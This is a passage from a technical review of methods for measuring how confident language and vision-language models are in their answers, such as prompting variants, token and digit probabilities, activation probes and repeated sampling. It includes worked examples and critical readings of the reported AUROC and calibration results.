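Xuan and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning improves calibration. That is plausible, but both models in the group come from one company that hasn't published how they work, so some other part of their training could be responsible.

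Xuan and colleagues propose their own method, Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting, which asks for confidence in two rounds. The model first describes the image and rates its confidence in the description. It then does the task and states a final confidence that takes the first rating into account. They tested the method on IsoBench with two Qwen2.5-VL models, comparing it with the plain request and with self-reflection, in which the model answers first and rates the answer in a second round.

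| Model | Plain: accuracy / ECE | Self-reflection: accuracy / ECE | Image first: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.7% / 0.467 | 47.7% / 0.436 | 49.2% / 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.7% / 0.431 | 52.3% / 0.402 | 57.0% / 0.365 |

For the larger model, calibration error fell by 6.6 points while accuracy rose by 3.3, so about half of the improvement probably came from better answers. The rest would correspond to average confidence falling from about 97% to 93.5%. Accounting for accuracy also removes most of the gain over self-reflection. On the game problems, self-reflection was better calibrated for both models.

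The method requires two calls. Xuan and colleagues' main results cover accuracy and calibration error, which don't show whether the method adds resolution or discrimination. A developer would need to measure AUROC and count the distinct scores before using the method to set a threshold.

### Varying the requested caution

In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask the same question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) uses the method as a baseline and gives the wording of the instructions. The most cautious one tells the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers".

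When GPT-3.5 counted objects in short texts, the very cautious prompt alone raised AUROC by 29%. Lowering every score by the same amount would not have changed AUROC. Answers with 100% confidence were right about half the time with the ordinary prompt and about 90% of the time with the cautious one, so the model had lowered its confidence more on wrong answers.

The full method combines the five replies by multiplying the average confidence, the share of replies that give the most common answer, and a measure of how steady the confidence is. Steadiness is 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the five confidences are 60, 80, 90, 95 and 100, and four of the answers agree. The average is 0.85, agreement is 0.8 and steadiness is 0.86, so the final score is 0.58. A model that gives the same answer with a confidence of 95 every time scores 0.95.

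Combining five coarse scores adds resolution, because many combinations are possible, and it can also improve discrimination. Zhou and colleagues report an AUROC gain of up to 43.3%, for GPT-4 on the counting task. Part of this best-case gain may come from agreement among the answers, which is useful even without instructions about caution. The method takes five calls, and the tests used text questions and models that are now old.

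### Rating the alternatives separately

A model that knows little about a topic may accept almost any claim about it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that reports 60% confidence that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that the same actor was born in 1990, although the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

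Their method, DINCO, has the model write alternatives to its answer and rate its confidence in each one in a separate request. If the scores for the original answer and the alternatives add up to more than 1, DINCO divides the original answer's score by that total. The scores for the two birth years add up to 1.2, so 0.6 becomes 0.5. A second, smaller model gives less weight to alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer.

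Dividing by the total can separate tied answers. Suppose a model gives two answers a confidence of 95 each. The first answer's score stays at 0.95 if its alternatives get 5 and 0, while the second's falls to 0.40 if its alternatives get 80 and 60. Each option must be scored in a separate request, because a model given all the options together can make its scores add up without making them more informative. Reflexive Guidance has this weakness, although its prompt doesn't require the scores to add up.

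DINCO averages the result with the share of repeated answers that agree with the original. On 1,000 trivia questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879 and cut the share of tied pairs from 33% to 0.2%. Dividing by the total without using the repeated answers gave an AUROC of 0.853. In this test, though, confidence was the probability of the token "Yes" when the model judged an answer, not a number the model wrote.

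The results were weaker when DINCO used only written confidence scores. For GPT-4.1 on a hard set of factual questions, this text-only version had a low calibration error of 0.161, but its AUROC of 0.605 was below the 0.632 obtained by asking the model for several guesses with a confidence for each. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, DINCO had the higher AUROC, 0.697 to 0.566. The method therefore adds resolution, but reliably adds discrimination only when token probabilities are available.

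Wang and Stengel-Eskin used five repeated answers and five alternatives. Because the model also had to rate the alternatives, this took 32% more compute than ten repeated answers. They tested the method only on text.

### Comparing two answers

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a mark. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) applies this to confidence. The model first answers every question in a set. It is then given two of the questions with its own answers and picks the one it is more confident it got right. Each question is compared with several others chosen at random, and a program turns the choices into scores, much as a chess federation turns results into ratings.

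One way to do this is a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a positive score *s*. The probability that the model prefers A to B is

*P*(A over B) = *s*<sub>A</sub>/(*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>)

and the program looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose a model has named the birds in three photographs, A, B and C, with a stated confidence of 95 each time. No threshold can separate them. The developer now asks for comparisons, changing the order of the photographs so that the choices can vary:

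| Pair | Comparisons | Result | Probability with scores of 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | A preferred twice | 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3 |
| B and C | 3 | B preferred twice | 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 |
| A and C | 5 | A preferred four times | 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5 |

Scores of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C match the results exactly. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which gives 1, 0.33 and 0. An option that won every comparison would have an infinite best-fitting score, so they also add a small penalty for extreme scores.

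The new scores are relative to the batch. The highest is always 1, even if every answer is wrong, so the scores can't be read as a measure of accuracy until a developer calibrates them. A working detector would also need to compare each new image with a fixed set of reference images, because otherwise the same threshold would mean different things in different batches.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 sets of text-only multiple-choice questions. The table shows the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The third column gives the result of combining the answers and stated confidences from 15 repeated replies.

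| Model | One stated number | 15 repeated replies | Comparisons, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4o | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.758 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Comparisons did better than a single stated confidence score for every model, so the method improves discrimination as well as resolution. Its advantage over repeated replies is much less certain. Its average is slightly higher (0.749 against 0.741), but only because of Llama, and repeated replies did better for three of the five models.

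Shrivastava and colleagues emphasize another measure, the average accuracy as the system answers more or fewer questions. On this measure, comparisons matched or beat repeated replies for four of the five models. They also gained 1.1 to 6.1 points over a single stated number. Finer scores alone don't explain that gain, because the researchers broke ties with a little random noise. However, they tuned the ranking method on 100 labelled examples where a dataset had enough of them.

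The comparison works better when the model is shown its own answers. When GPT-4o judged only which question was harder, its result on this measure fell from 87.2% to 81.9%. Asking it to explain each choice didn't help, and it sometimes invented evidence for both options.

The method takes one call to answer each question, plus 5 to 15 for comparisons. Going from 10 calls to 15 gave GPT-4o no gain over repeated replies, while Llama was still improving. With images, every comparison would need two pictures, and Shrivastava and colleagues did not test whether models can compare their confidence in answers about images.

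## Reading the probabilities and activations behind the number

The prompting methods need only the model's text replies. A developer who can also read token probabilities can sometimes distinguish between two replies of "95", because the probabilities behind them can differ. With an open-weight model, a program can also read the internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes to produce each token.

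### Averaging over the digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues ask for confidence in the usual way, but replace the written number with an average over the digits the model might have written. If *d* runs over the digits from 0 to 9,

score = Σ 10*d* × *P*(tens digit is *d*) + Σ *d* × *P*(units digit is *d*)

Suppose a model writes 95. For the tens digit, 9 had a probability of 0.8 and 8 had 0.2. For the units digit, 5 had a probability of 0.7 and 0 had 0.3. The tens contribute 10 × (9 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2) = 88 and the units contribute 5 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 3.5, so the score is 91.5. Another reply of 95, with nearly all the probability on those two digits, would score close to 95, so a threshold can separate the two replies even though the model wrote the same number in both.

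The formula treats the two digits as independent, but the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit the model has already written. An interface returns only the probabilities that follow the 9 the model wrote, not those that would have followed an 8. In this example, the exact average must lie between 90.8 and 92.6, so the error is small. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this error because the tens digit matters far more than the units digit.

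The error is larger when a model is evenly split between 85 and 90, which is realistic because models often write multiples of five. The exact average is 87.5. If the model writes 90, the formula gives 85 for the tens and 0 for the units, for a score of 85. If it writes 85, the units add 5 and the score is 90, so the reply with the lower written number gets the higher score.

A confidence of 100 causes more trouble because the formula covers only two digits. If each digit is a separate token, 100 begins with a 1, which the formula counts as 10. Suppose the first digit is 9 with a probability of 0.7 and 1 with a probability of 0.3, and the 1 always leads to 100. With the same units as before, the score is 69.5, although the true average is about 95. Merdjanovska and colleagues don't discuss this case. It can't have come up often on SST-2, their film-review task, because Qwen3-32B never wrote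 100 there. But Qwen3-30B wrote 100 for more than half of its answers in Dai and Wang's test, and a developer using such a model would need a special rule for 100.

Both problems disappear if the model's vocabulary has a single token for each number from 0 to 100. *ConfTuner* (2025), a paper on a training method, converts the model's raw scores for those 101 tokens into probabilities that add up to 1, which a program can average over directly. A scale from 0 to 9 would also work, since each answer is then a single digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried that scale for written numbers and found that they clustered even more tightly, but did not combine it with digit probabilities.

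### Many more values, little more information

The table compares the digit method with three others on the four text classification tasks, using Qwen3-32B. The cost is relative to asking for a label alone.

| Score | Share of answers with the five most common values | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Digit probabilities | 1% | 0.670 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, with a second guess | 93% | 0.689 | 2.3 |
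| Token probability of the label | 0% | 0.623 | 1.0 |

The model wrote at most 12 different numbers on each task. Using the digit probabilities increased this to between 630 and 2,227 distinct scores, but raised the average AUROC by less than one point. Asking the model for its two best guesses, with a confidence for each, raised AUROC three times as much, although the scores stayed as clustered as before.

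The extra thresholds are still useful because they reduce the share of answers that must be rejected to reach 98% accuracy on SST-2 from 39.7% to 28.1%. But adding random noise to the old scores could have done this too. The published accuracies imply that the roughly 140 tied answers between the two nearest old thresholds included seven mistakes. Rejecting answers from that group at random would reach 98% accuracy with about 26% of all answers rejected on average. The reduction therefore comes from having more thresholds and isn't evidence of a better ranking.

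The area under the accuracy-rejection curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, partly because the stepwise version of this measure penalises gaps between thresholds. The new scores correlated strongly with the old ones (0.89 on average), as expected for two readings of the same number. When one number has nearly all the probability, as the top score did in Mazzaccara and colleagues' experiment, the probability-weighted average is almost the same as the score the model wrote.

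The method takes no more compute than an ordinary request for confidence, so it is worth trying wherever token probabilities are available. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested it only on text and did not measure FPR@95.

### Answer probabilities for image questions

A program can also use the probability of the answer itself instead of the confidence number. For an answer of several tokens, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) defines that probability as the product of the token probabilities. This penalises long answers, since three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses the geometric mean, which gives 0.9 for any number of tokens at 0.9 each.

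Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty because the answer is one letter or digit. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang and colleagues used six sets of multiple-choice questions about images to compare token probability with stated confidence. They took the probabilities of the option labels at the point where the model answers and rescaled them to add up to 1. They also had the model write a confidence from 0 to 100 for every option. Both scores are for the option with the highest token probability.

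The table shows some of the results, including those for a fused score that combines the two signals. All figures are percentages.

| Model and questions | Token probability: AUROC / ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC / ECE | Fused score: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 91.33 / 7.61 | 69.67 / 6.04 | 90.84 / 1.92 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 74.01 / 28.37 | 58.98 / 21.68 | 72.89 / 7.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | 90.40 / 4.44 | 45.92 / 37.64 | 90.42 / 2.24 |
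| InternVL3.5-8B, MMBench | 88.86 / 5.63 | 72.93 / 9.35 | 89.12 / 3.35 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMMU-Pro | 50.29 / 51.36 | 70.40 / 41.91 | 60.48 / 2.41 |

On MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, GPT-4o's stated confidence had lower calibration error than its token probability but was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer who compared only calibration error would choose the wrong score for catching mistakes. Token probability had the higher AUROC, which measures that separation, for all seven models in the main comparison on MMBench, MMStar and ConBench.

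On MMMU-Pro, a hard test of academic subjects, however, stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability for at least four of the five open-weight models. For InternVL2.5-4B, the AUROC was 77.71% with stated confidence and 31.64% with token probability, so wrong answers tended to have higher token probabilities than correct ones.

GPT-4o's token probabilities also failed on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, with an AUROC of 52.80%. This may be a fault in the measurement. The published precision figures imply that only about 21% of the answers scored this way were right, but Dang and colleagues report 68% accuracy for GPT-4o on AI2D. The program may have matched tokens to the wrong options. To avoid this kind of error, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* requires the stated confidence, the token probability and the correctness label to refer to the same answer.

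Dang and colleagues tried six prompt styles, including one that told the model to act as a cautious, humble expert, but most stated confidence scores still fell between 95 and 100. On MMBench, the scores from four open-weight models had AUROCs of only 55% to 63% with that prompt and with another that asked the model to examine each option first.

### Combining the two signals

The fused score uses five inputs. Three are log-odds, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which spread out values near 0 and 1. They come from the token probability *p*, the stated confidence *s* and a measure of how well these agree,

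agreement = exp(−(*p* − *s*)²/τ)

where τ sets how quickly agreement falls as the two scores move apart. If τ is 0.1, scores of 0.90 and 0.95 have an agreement of 0.98, while 0.60 and 0.95 have an agreement of 0.29. The other two inputs are the gap between the two most probable options and the negative entropy, which is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer options.

A logistic model, fitted to labelled examples, turns a weighted sum of these inputs into a probability that the answer is right. No weight can be negative, so raising an input never lowers the score. Finally, the program shifts all the scores so that their average matches the model's accuracy, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

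Fusion greatly reduced calibration error but often did not improve AUROC. On MMBench, GPT-4o's fused score ranked answers slightly worse than token probability alone. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, fusion reduced calibration error to 2.41%, but its AUROC was ten points lower than that of stated confidence. Dang and colleagues compare a score fitted to labelled data with two raw scores, so much of the improvement in calibration may come from the fitting. A fairer comparison would recalibrate the token probability on the same examples.

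Clustering also limits what fusion can add. If a model always states 95, the agreement between its stated confidence and the token probability depends only on the token probability, so the fused score contains no additional information.

When a reply has no readable confidence number, Dang and colleagues fill in 50, whereas Kim and colleagues leave faulty replies out. Filling in 50 keeps the question in the results but gives every such reply the same score. Suppose a model gets 1,000 answers right, 60 of those replies lack a number, and every number the model writes is 80 or above. Only 940 right answers score 80 or more, so a detector that must accept 95% of all 1,000 has to lower its threshold to 50. It then accepts every wrong answer too, and FPR@95 is 100%.

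The 50 assigned to an unreadable reply doesn't measure doubt, since a model can make a formatting error on an easy question. In the fused score, token probabilities can separate replies tied at 50. A developer who has only the written numbers could handle unreadable replies under a separate rule, such as asking the model again or sending them to a person.

### Asking whether the answer is true

Another method, called P(True), does not ask the model to state a number. The model answers the question, then sees its answer in a second request and judges whether it is true or false. The score is the probability of the token for "true", whichever word the model writes. In *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025) adapted the method to images by showing the picture again with the question, the proposed answer and the two options.

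P(True) can take practically any value between 0 and 1, and a preference for round numbers can't affect it. A closely related score, Qwen3-8B's probability of "Yes", did well on text in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test, with an AUROC of 0.817.

The results for images are much worse. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight multimodal models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-27B, on seven sets of image questions. P(True) had an average AUROC of 55.66%, barely better than chance. Most of its values were below 0.2 or above 0.8, and its calibration error was 38%. A written confidence score, requested after the answer, was again more informative than the finer-grained P(True), with an AUROC of 65.63% even though nearly all its values were above 0.8.

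Zollicoffer and colleagues found somewhat higher figures when four older models counted shapes or line crossings, with average AUROCs between 58% and 70%. A model that misreads a picture once may well misread it again when it checks its answer. This could explain part of the gap between text and images, but neither experiment tested it.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe uses a model's activations, rather than its stated confidence, to estimate whether its answer is right. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers, saves some of its activations for each question, and marks each of the model's answers right or wrong. The developer then trains a small classifier to predict these marks from the activations. For a new question, the classifier gives a probability that the model's answer is right, and two answers rarely get exactly the same probability.

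Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared several probes on the same five models. A simple probe that reads the activations at the end of the prompt had an average AUROC of 76.57%, about 11 points above written confidence. Because this probe runs before the model starts to answer, a system could send a doubtful image to a person without generating a reply.

The paper's own method, BICR, adds a training penalty meant to catch cases where the model answers from the wording of the question and ignores the picture. For each question the model got right, the probe also receives the activations that the model produces when a black rectangle replaces the image. If the probe's confidence with the real image isn't higher by a set margin, the penalty equals the shortfall. With a margin of 0.2, for example, confidences of 0.8 for the real image and 0.7 for the black one give a penalty of 0.1. After training,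 the probe needs only the real image. Its average AUROC was 78.63%, compared with 75.31% when it was trained without the penalty.

Not every method trained on activations did well. One that measures how stable they are under small disturbances averaged 63.10%, below written confidence.

The probes were trained on 20,000 questions from GQA, a dataset about everyday photographs, and six of the seven test sets were not used in training. But about 71% of the test questions came from GQA and POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture. BICR's advantage in AUROC was smaller on the harder medical, financial and academic questions.

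Mann, Saravanan and colleagues found even larger differences between sets of questions in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On a difficult version of POPE, probes had AUROCs of 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.738 for PaliGemma and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL, while the probability of the output token was close to chance for all three, at 0.53 to 0.55. But across four sets of questions, the probe did better than token probability in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, a general set of image questions, token probability had an AUROC of 0.892 and the probe 0.795.

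Mann and colleagues also tested whether a model is more reliable when its attention is concentrated on one part of the image. Measures of this concentration were roughly at chance in predicting whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Covering the parts of the image with the most attention did lower accuracy, so the model was using them.

### Reading the first ten tokens

Multi-token reliability estimation, a method from Zollicoffer and colleagues, reads the model's raw scores for every token in its vocabulary, about 32,000 numbers at each step, for up to the first ten tokens of a reply. The model computes these scores just before it picks each token. An earlier method used only the first token's scores, which may not show an error that develops later in the reply.

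For each token, a small trained network estimates the probability *p* that the reply is reliable. The program adds up ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) over the tokens and accepts the reply if the total is zero or more. This treats each token as independent evidence, which exaggerates certainty. Ten tokens with a *p* of 0.6 each give a total of 4.05, equivalent to a probability of 98%, even if all ten reflect the same clue. The total can still rank replies well, but it needs recalibrating before a developer can read it as a probability.

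Zollicoffer and colleagues report that the method raised AUROC by 9.4 points over the first-token probe and by 12.1 points over P(True). The gain over the first-token probe depended on the task. AUROC rose from 87.06% to 92.44% for counting overlapping circles, but stayed at about 71% for judging answers to MathVista's visual math problems. For spotting unsafe requests, the first token was already enough. The four models were old and had about 7 billion parameters, such as LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4.

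### What a probe may be measuring

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a probe detects errors in particular answers. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all help predict whether an answer is right, so a probe can score well by detecting these alone. Its comparison therefore includes a classifier that uses only eleven features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences.

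*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on language models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to telling right answers from wrong ones across different questions once the comparison accounted for difficulty. They still helped tell right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty can't be the explanation.

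Both works study reasoning in text, but the concern also applies to image tests that combine easy and hard question sets. A developer who wants to send risky cases to a person may not mind if a probe mostly detects difficulty. But the probe could fail when the mix of questions changes, so the developer should test it on images and questions like those the system will receive.

### Access

The methods need different kinds of access to the model:

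| Method | What the program must read | Extra request to the model | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit probabilities | Token probabilities where the number appears | No | No |
| Answer probability | Token probabilities where the answer appears | No | No |
| Fused score | Answer probabilities and stated confidence | No | Yes |
| P(True) | Token probabilities in the second reply | Yes | No |
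| Multi-token estimation | Raw scores for the whole vocabulary | No | Yes |
| Activation probe | Internal activations | No | Yes |

Developers can read both token probabilities and activations from an open-weight model on their own hardware, but company interfaces provide much less. Dang and colleagues describe token probabilities as readily available through standard interfaces, while Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among those that don't return them. Neither description fits every model, since some versions of GPT and Gemini reportedly return them and others don't.

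Even an interface that returns token probabilities usually lists only the few most likely tokens at each position. That is often enough to score an option letter. Karmakar and Chatterjee use either the letter's probability alone or its share of the total probability of all the option letters in the list. If A has 0.60, B has 0.20 and the rest is on tokens that aren't option letters, A scores 0.60 by the first definition and 0.75 by the second. A short list doesn't include the 32,000 scores per token that multi-token estimation uses, and no list of output tokens contains the activations that a probe needs.

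Reasoning creates another problem for answer probabilities. The reasoning may already have determined the answer before the model writes its final letter, which makes that letter highly probable whether it is right or wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee note that if the program reads the first token of the reply instead, it doesn't measure the probability of the final answer. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that when Qwen3-32B's reasoning was switched on, the AUROC of the label's token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.66.

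## Comparing repeated answers and altered images

A developer can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Models usually pick tokens at random from the likely ones, so an answer that keeps changing is more likely to be a guess. This method needs only the text of the replies, so it works with closed models. Related methods alter the image or the question between runs to test whether the answer depends on what the image shows.

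### Counting agreeing answers

If a model answers a yes-or-no question *n* times, the number of yeses can be anything from 0 to *n*, so the score has only *n* + 1 possible values. Suppose a developer asks four times whether a photograph shows a bird on the list. The model answers yes 90% of the time for familiar photographs and 20% of the time for unfamiliar ones, and the replies are independent.

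| Yeses needed to accept | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 18.1% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 59.0% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

With a single reply, FPR@95 would be 100%, because only 90% of familiar photographs get a yes. With four replies, it falls to 18.1%. The second threshold would give 2.7%, but it narrowly misses the 95% target, so having few thresholds still raises the false positive rate.

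Asking repeatedly works better when the replies are independent. Suppose the model always gives the same reply to the same photograph, and 10% of the familiar photographs always get a no. These all score 0, so FPR@95 is 100% however many times the developer asks, even though the model's overall rates of yes are the same as with independent replies. Sampling helps only when the model's replies vary on the photographs it gets wrong.

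Averaging the stated confidence over several replies has the same weakness. If a model only writes 90, 95 or 100, the average of four replies can take nine different values, but it is still 95 whenever all four replies give 95.

### Three signals compared

*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) compared repeated answers with stated confidence and token probability. The study tested three open-weight models on 500 to 550 questions from each of three datasets: MMMU Pro; Visual7W, which tests basic visual understanding; and Dyn-VQA, which requires outside knowledge and multi-step reasoning.

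For the agreement score, each model gave one reference answer and ten randomly sampled ones, and a small language model judged which of the ten meant the same as the reference. Ding and colleagues used each signal to classify answers as confident or not confident. The table shows the percentage of answers that were either confident and right or not confident and wrong.

| Model and questions | Stated, certain or uncertain | Stated probability with tuned threshold | Token probability | Agreement |
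|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Dyn-VQA | 76.2 | 59.6 | 79.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Visual7W | 58.4 | 58.2 | 60.2 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMMU Pro | 49.1 | 58.6 | 60.7 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Dyn-VQA | 53.4 | 79.7 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Visual7W | 41.4 | 61.4 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMMU Pro | 25.1 | 60.9 | 68.0 | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, Dyn-VQA | 65.3 | 69.1 | 79.3 | 80.3 |
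| DeepSeek-VL2, Visual7W | 28.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, MMMU Pro | 27.3 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 60.0 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that agreement and token probability are more reliable than stated confidence. The comparison is not quite fair because they tuned a threshold on separate examples for those two signals but not for the plain statement of certainty. When they asked for a probability between 0 and 1 and tuned a threshold for that too, LLaVA's match on MMMU Pro rose from 25.1% to 60.9%. Much of the gap in the table therefore comes from the tuning.

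A method that marks every answer as doubtful can also score well on this measure. LLaVA got only 8.8% of the Dyn-VQA questions right when asked for an answer and its certainty together, so such a method would match 91.2% of the time, better than any signal in the table. The same is true for the other two models on Dyn-VQA. The high figures on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that a signal can rank answers.

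Agreement did worst with Qwen2.5-VL, which tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Adding slight noise to the image raised its match on Dyn-VQA from 54.5% to 73.1%, and rewording the question raised it to 80.3%. On the other two datasets, neither change shifted the match by more than three points. Even the improved figures are below the 81.5% that doubting every answer would give, so a badly placed threshold was probably part of the problem.

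Other models also repeat their mistakes. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) used 20 sampled answers per question to measure the confidence of eight open-weight models on medical images. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 95.4% but an accuracy of 65.1%. Even if all 20 samples agreed whenever the model was right, an average of at least 87%, or more than 17 of the 20, must have agreed when it was wrong. The 8-billion-parameter version had a similar gap between confidence and accuracy, so using the larger model did not solve the problem.

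### Combining agreement with stated confidence

When two answers have the same stated confidence, agreement across repeated answers can separate them, and vice versa. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, by Han, Shin and colleagues, tested a simple combination of the two measures on 94 multiple-choice cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had one to five images and a line or two about the patient. Four models answered every case 20 times, stating a confidence from 0% to 100% each time.

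The combined score adds up the confidence stated for each option and divides each sum by the total number of replies. If 15 replies choose option A with an average confidence of 90 and five choose B with an average of 80, A gets 15 × 90/20 = 67.5 and B gets 20. The score for the case is the higher of the two. When all 20 replies agree, the score equals their average stated confidence, so two unanimous cases can get different scores. The table shows AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

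| Model | Accuracy by majority vote | First stated confidence | Average stated confidence | Share of replies for top answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.3% | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 55.3% | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

For Gemini, a single stated confidence score was barely better than chance, and most of the improvement came from agreement among repeated answers. Combining confidence with agreement helped a little for all four models. For Claude, however, the confidence stated in its first reply did better than any measure calculated from 20 replies.

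The differences between methods are small for a test of this size. The 95% confidence interval is 0.731 to 0.920 for Gemini's combined score and 0.682 to 0.897 for agreement alone. Han and colleagues devised the combined score after collecting the data and tested it on the same cases, so it may do less well on new ones. They acknowledge this and call for a test on other data.

Calibration improved more clearly. GPT-5's calibration error was 0.098 with the combined score and 0.172 with the average stated confidence. The improvement is partly arithmetic, since these models were overconfident and multiplying their confidence by the share of agreeing replies can only lower it.

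### Measuring the spread in meaning

Counting answers treats "sparrow" and "finch" as no closer to each other than "sparrow" and "lorry". It also needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers are the same. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, avoid both problems by using the model's internal activations. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question *k* times.
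2. For each answer, the program takes the activations at the end of the text and scales them to a vector, or arrow, of length 1. Answers with similar meanings should have arrows that point in similar directions.
3. The program calculates the volume that the arrows span. The volume is small if they all point the same way and larger if they spread out.
4. The program then adjusts for what Lau and colleagues call incoherence, which is 1 − *p* for an answer to which the model gave probability *p*.

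The uncertainty score is *V* = *U* + α*Q*, where

*U* = (1/2*k*) ln det(*G* + ε*I*) and *Q* = (1/*k*) Σ(1 − *p*)

*G* is a table of similarities between every pair of answers, and its determinant, det, is the square of the volume. The small constant ε, multiplied by the identity matrix *I*, keeps the logarithm finite when all the answers are the same. Two answers with a similarity of 0.99 give a determinant of 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02, while a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75 and therefore a higher uncertainty. The constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale, and a developer can set it without labelled examples.

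*Q* estimates the chance that two answers drawn at random from the model would differ. It also distinguishes between questions on which every sampled answer is the same, because the probability of that answer can be 0.7 for one question and 0.95 for another.

Lau and colleagues give two examples of how the terms complement each other. In the first, a model was asked to count objects and answered 10, while its other samples included 6, 7 and 8. *U* was low because numbers have similar arrows, but *Q* was high because the probability was spread over many numbers. In the second, the model was asked about a "No Littering" sign and gave "Parking" a high probability, so *Q* was low. But the samples also included "Traffic", "Dump" and "Truck", whose arrows are far enough apart to raise *U*.

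Across eight sets of questions about images, audio and video, UMPIRE had an average AUROC of 0.818. EigenScore, which also measures how far apart the answers are, had 0.807, the best of the other methods in the main comparison. The spread in meaning, *U*, contributed little to UMPIRE's AUROC. When Lau and colleagues tested the terms separately, *Q* alone averaged 0.813 and the full score 0.812, though adding *U* lowered the calibration error from 0.071 to 0.062.

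UMPIRE needs activations and token probabilities, but a developer can apply it to a closed model by having a small open-weight model read the closed model's answers. With LLaVA-1.5-13B as the reader, the AUROC for GPT-4o's answers to 3,000 everyday image questions was 0.890. The reader's probabilities are a weak point because they come from a different model than the one that gave the answers. In a test with six readers, *U* alone ranked answers better than the full score did for four of the readers.

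### Error rates at a fixed threshold

Few studies of these methods say what happens at a particular threshold. Lau and colleagues do, in a table of true positive rates at false positive rates of 1% and 10%. They treat the score as a detector of errors, so the positives are presumably the wrong answers. The true positive rate is then the share of wrong answers that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. These are averages over the eight sets of questions:

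| Method | Wrong answers caught, flagging 1% of right ones | Wrong answers caught, flagging 10% of right ones |
|---|---|---|
| UMPIRE | 19.6% | 51.4% |
| EigenScore | 17.2% | 48.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 13.7% | 45.0% |
| Length-normalised entropy | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Length-normalised entropy uses the average probability of the tokens in each answer.

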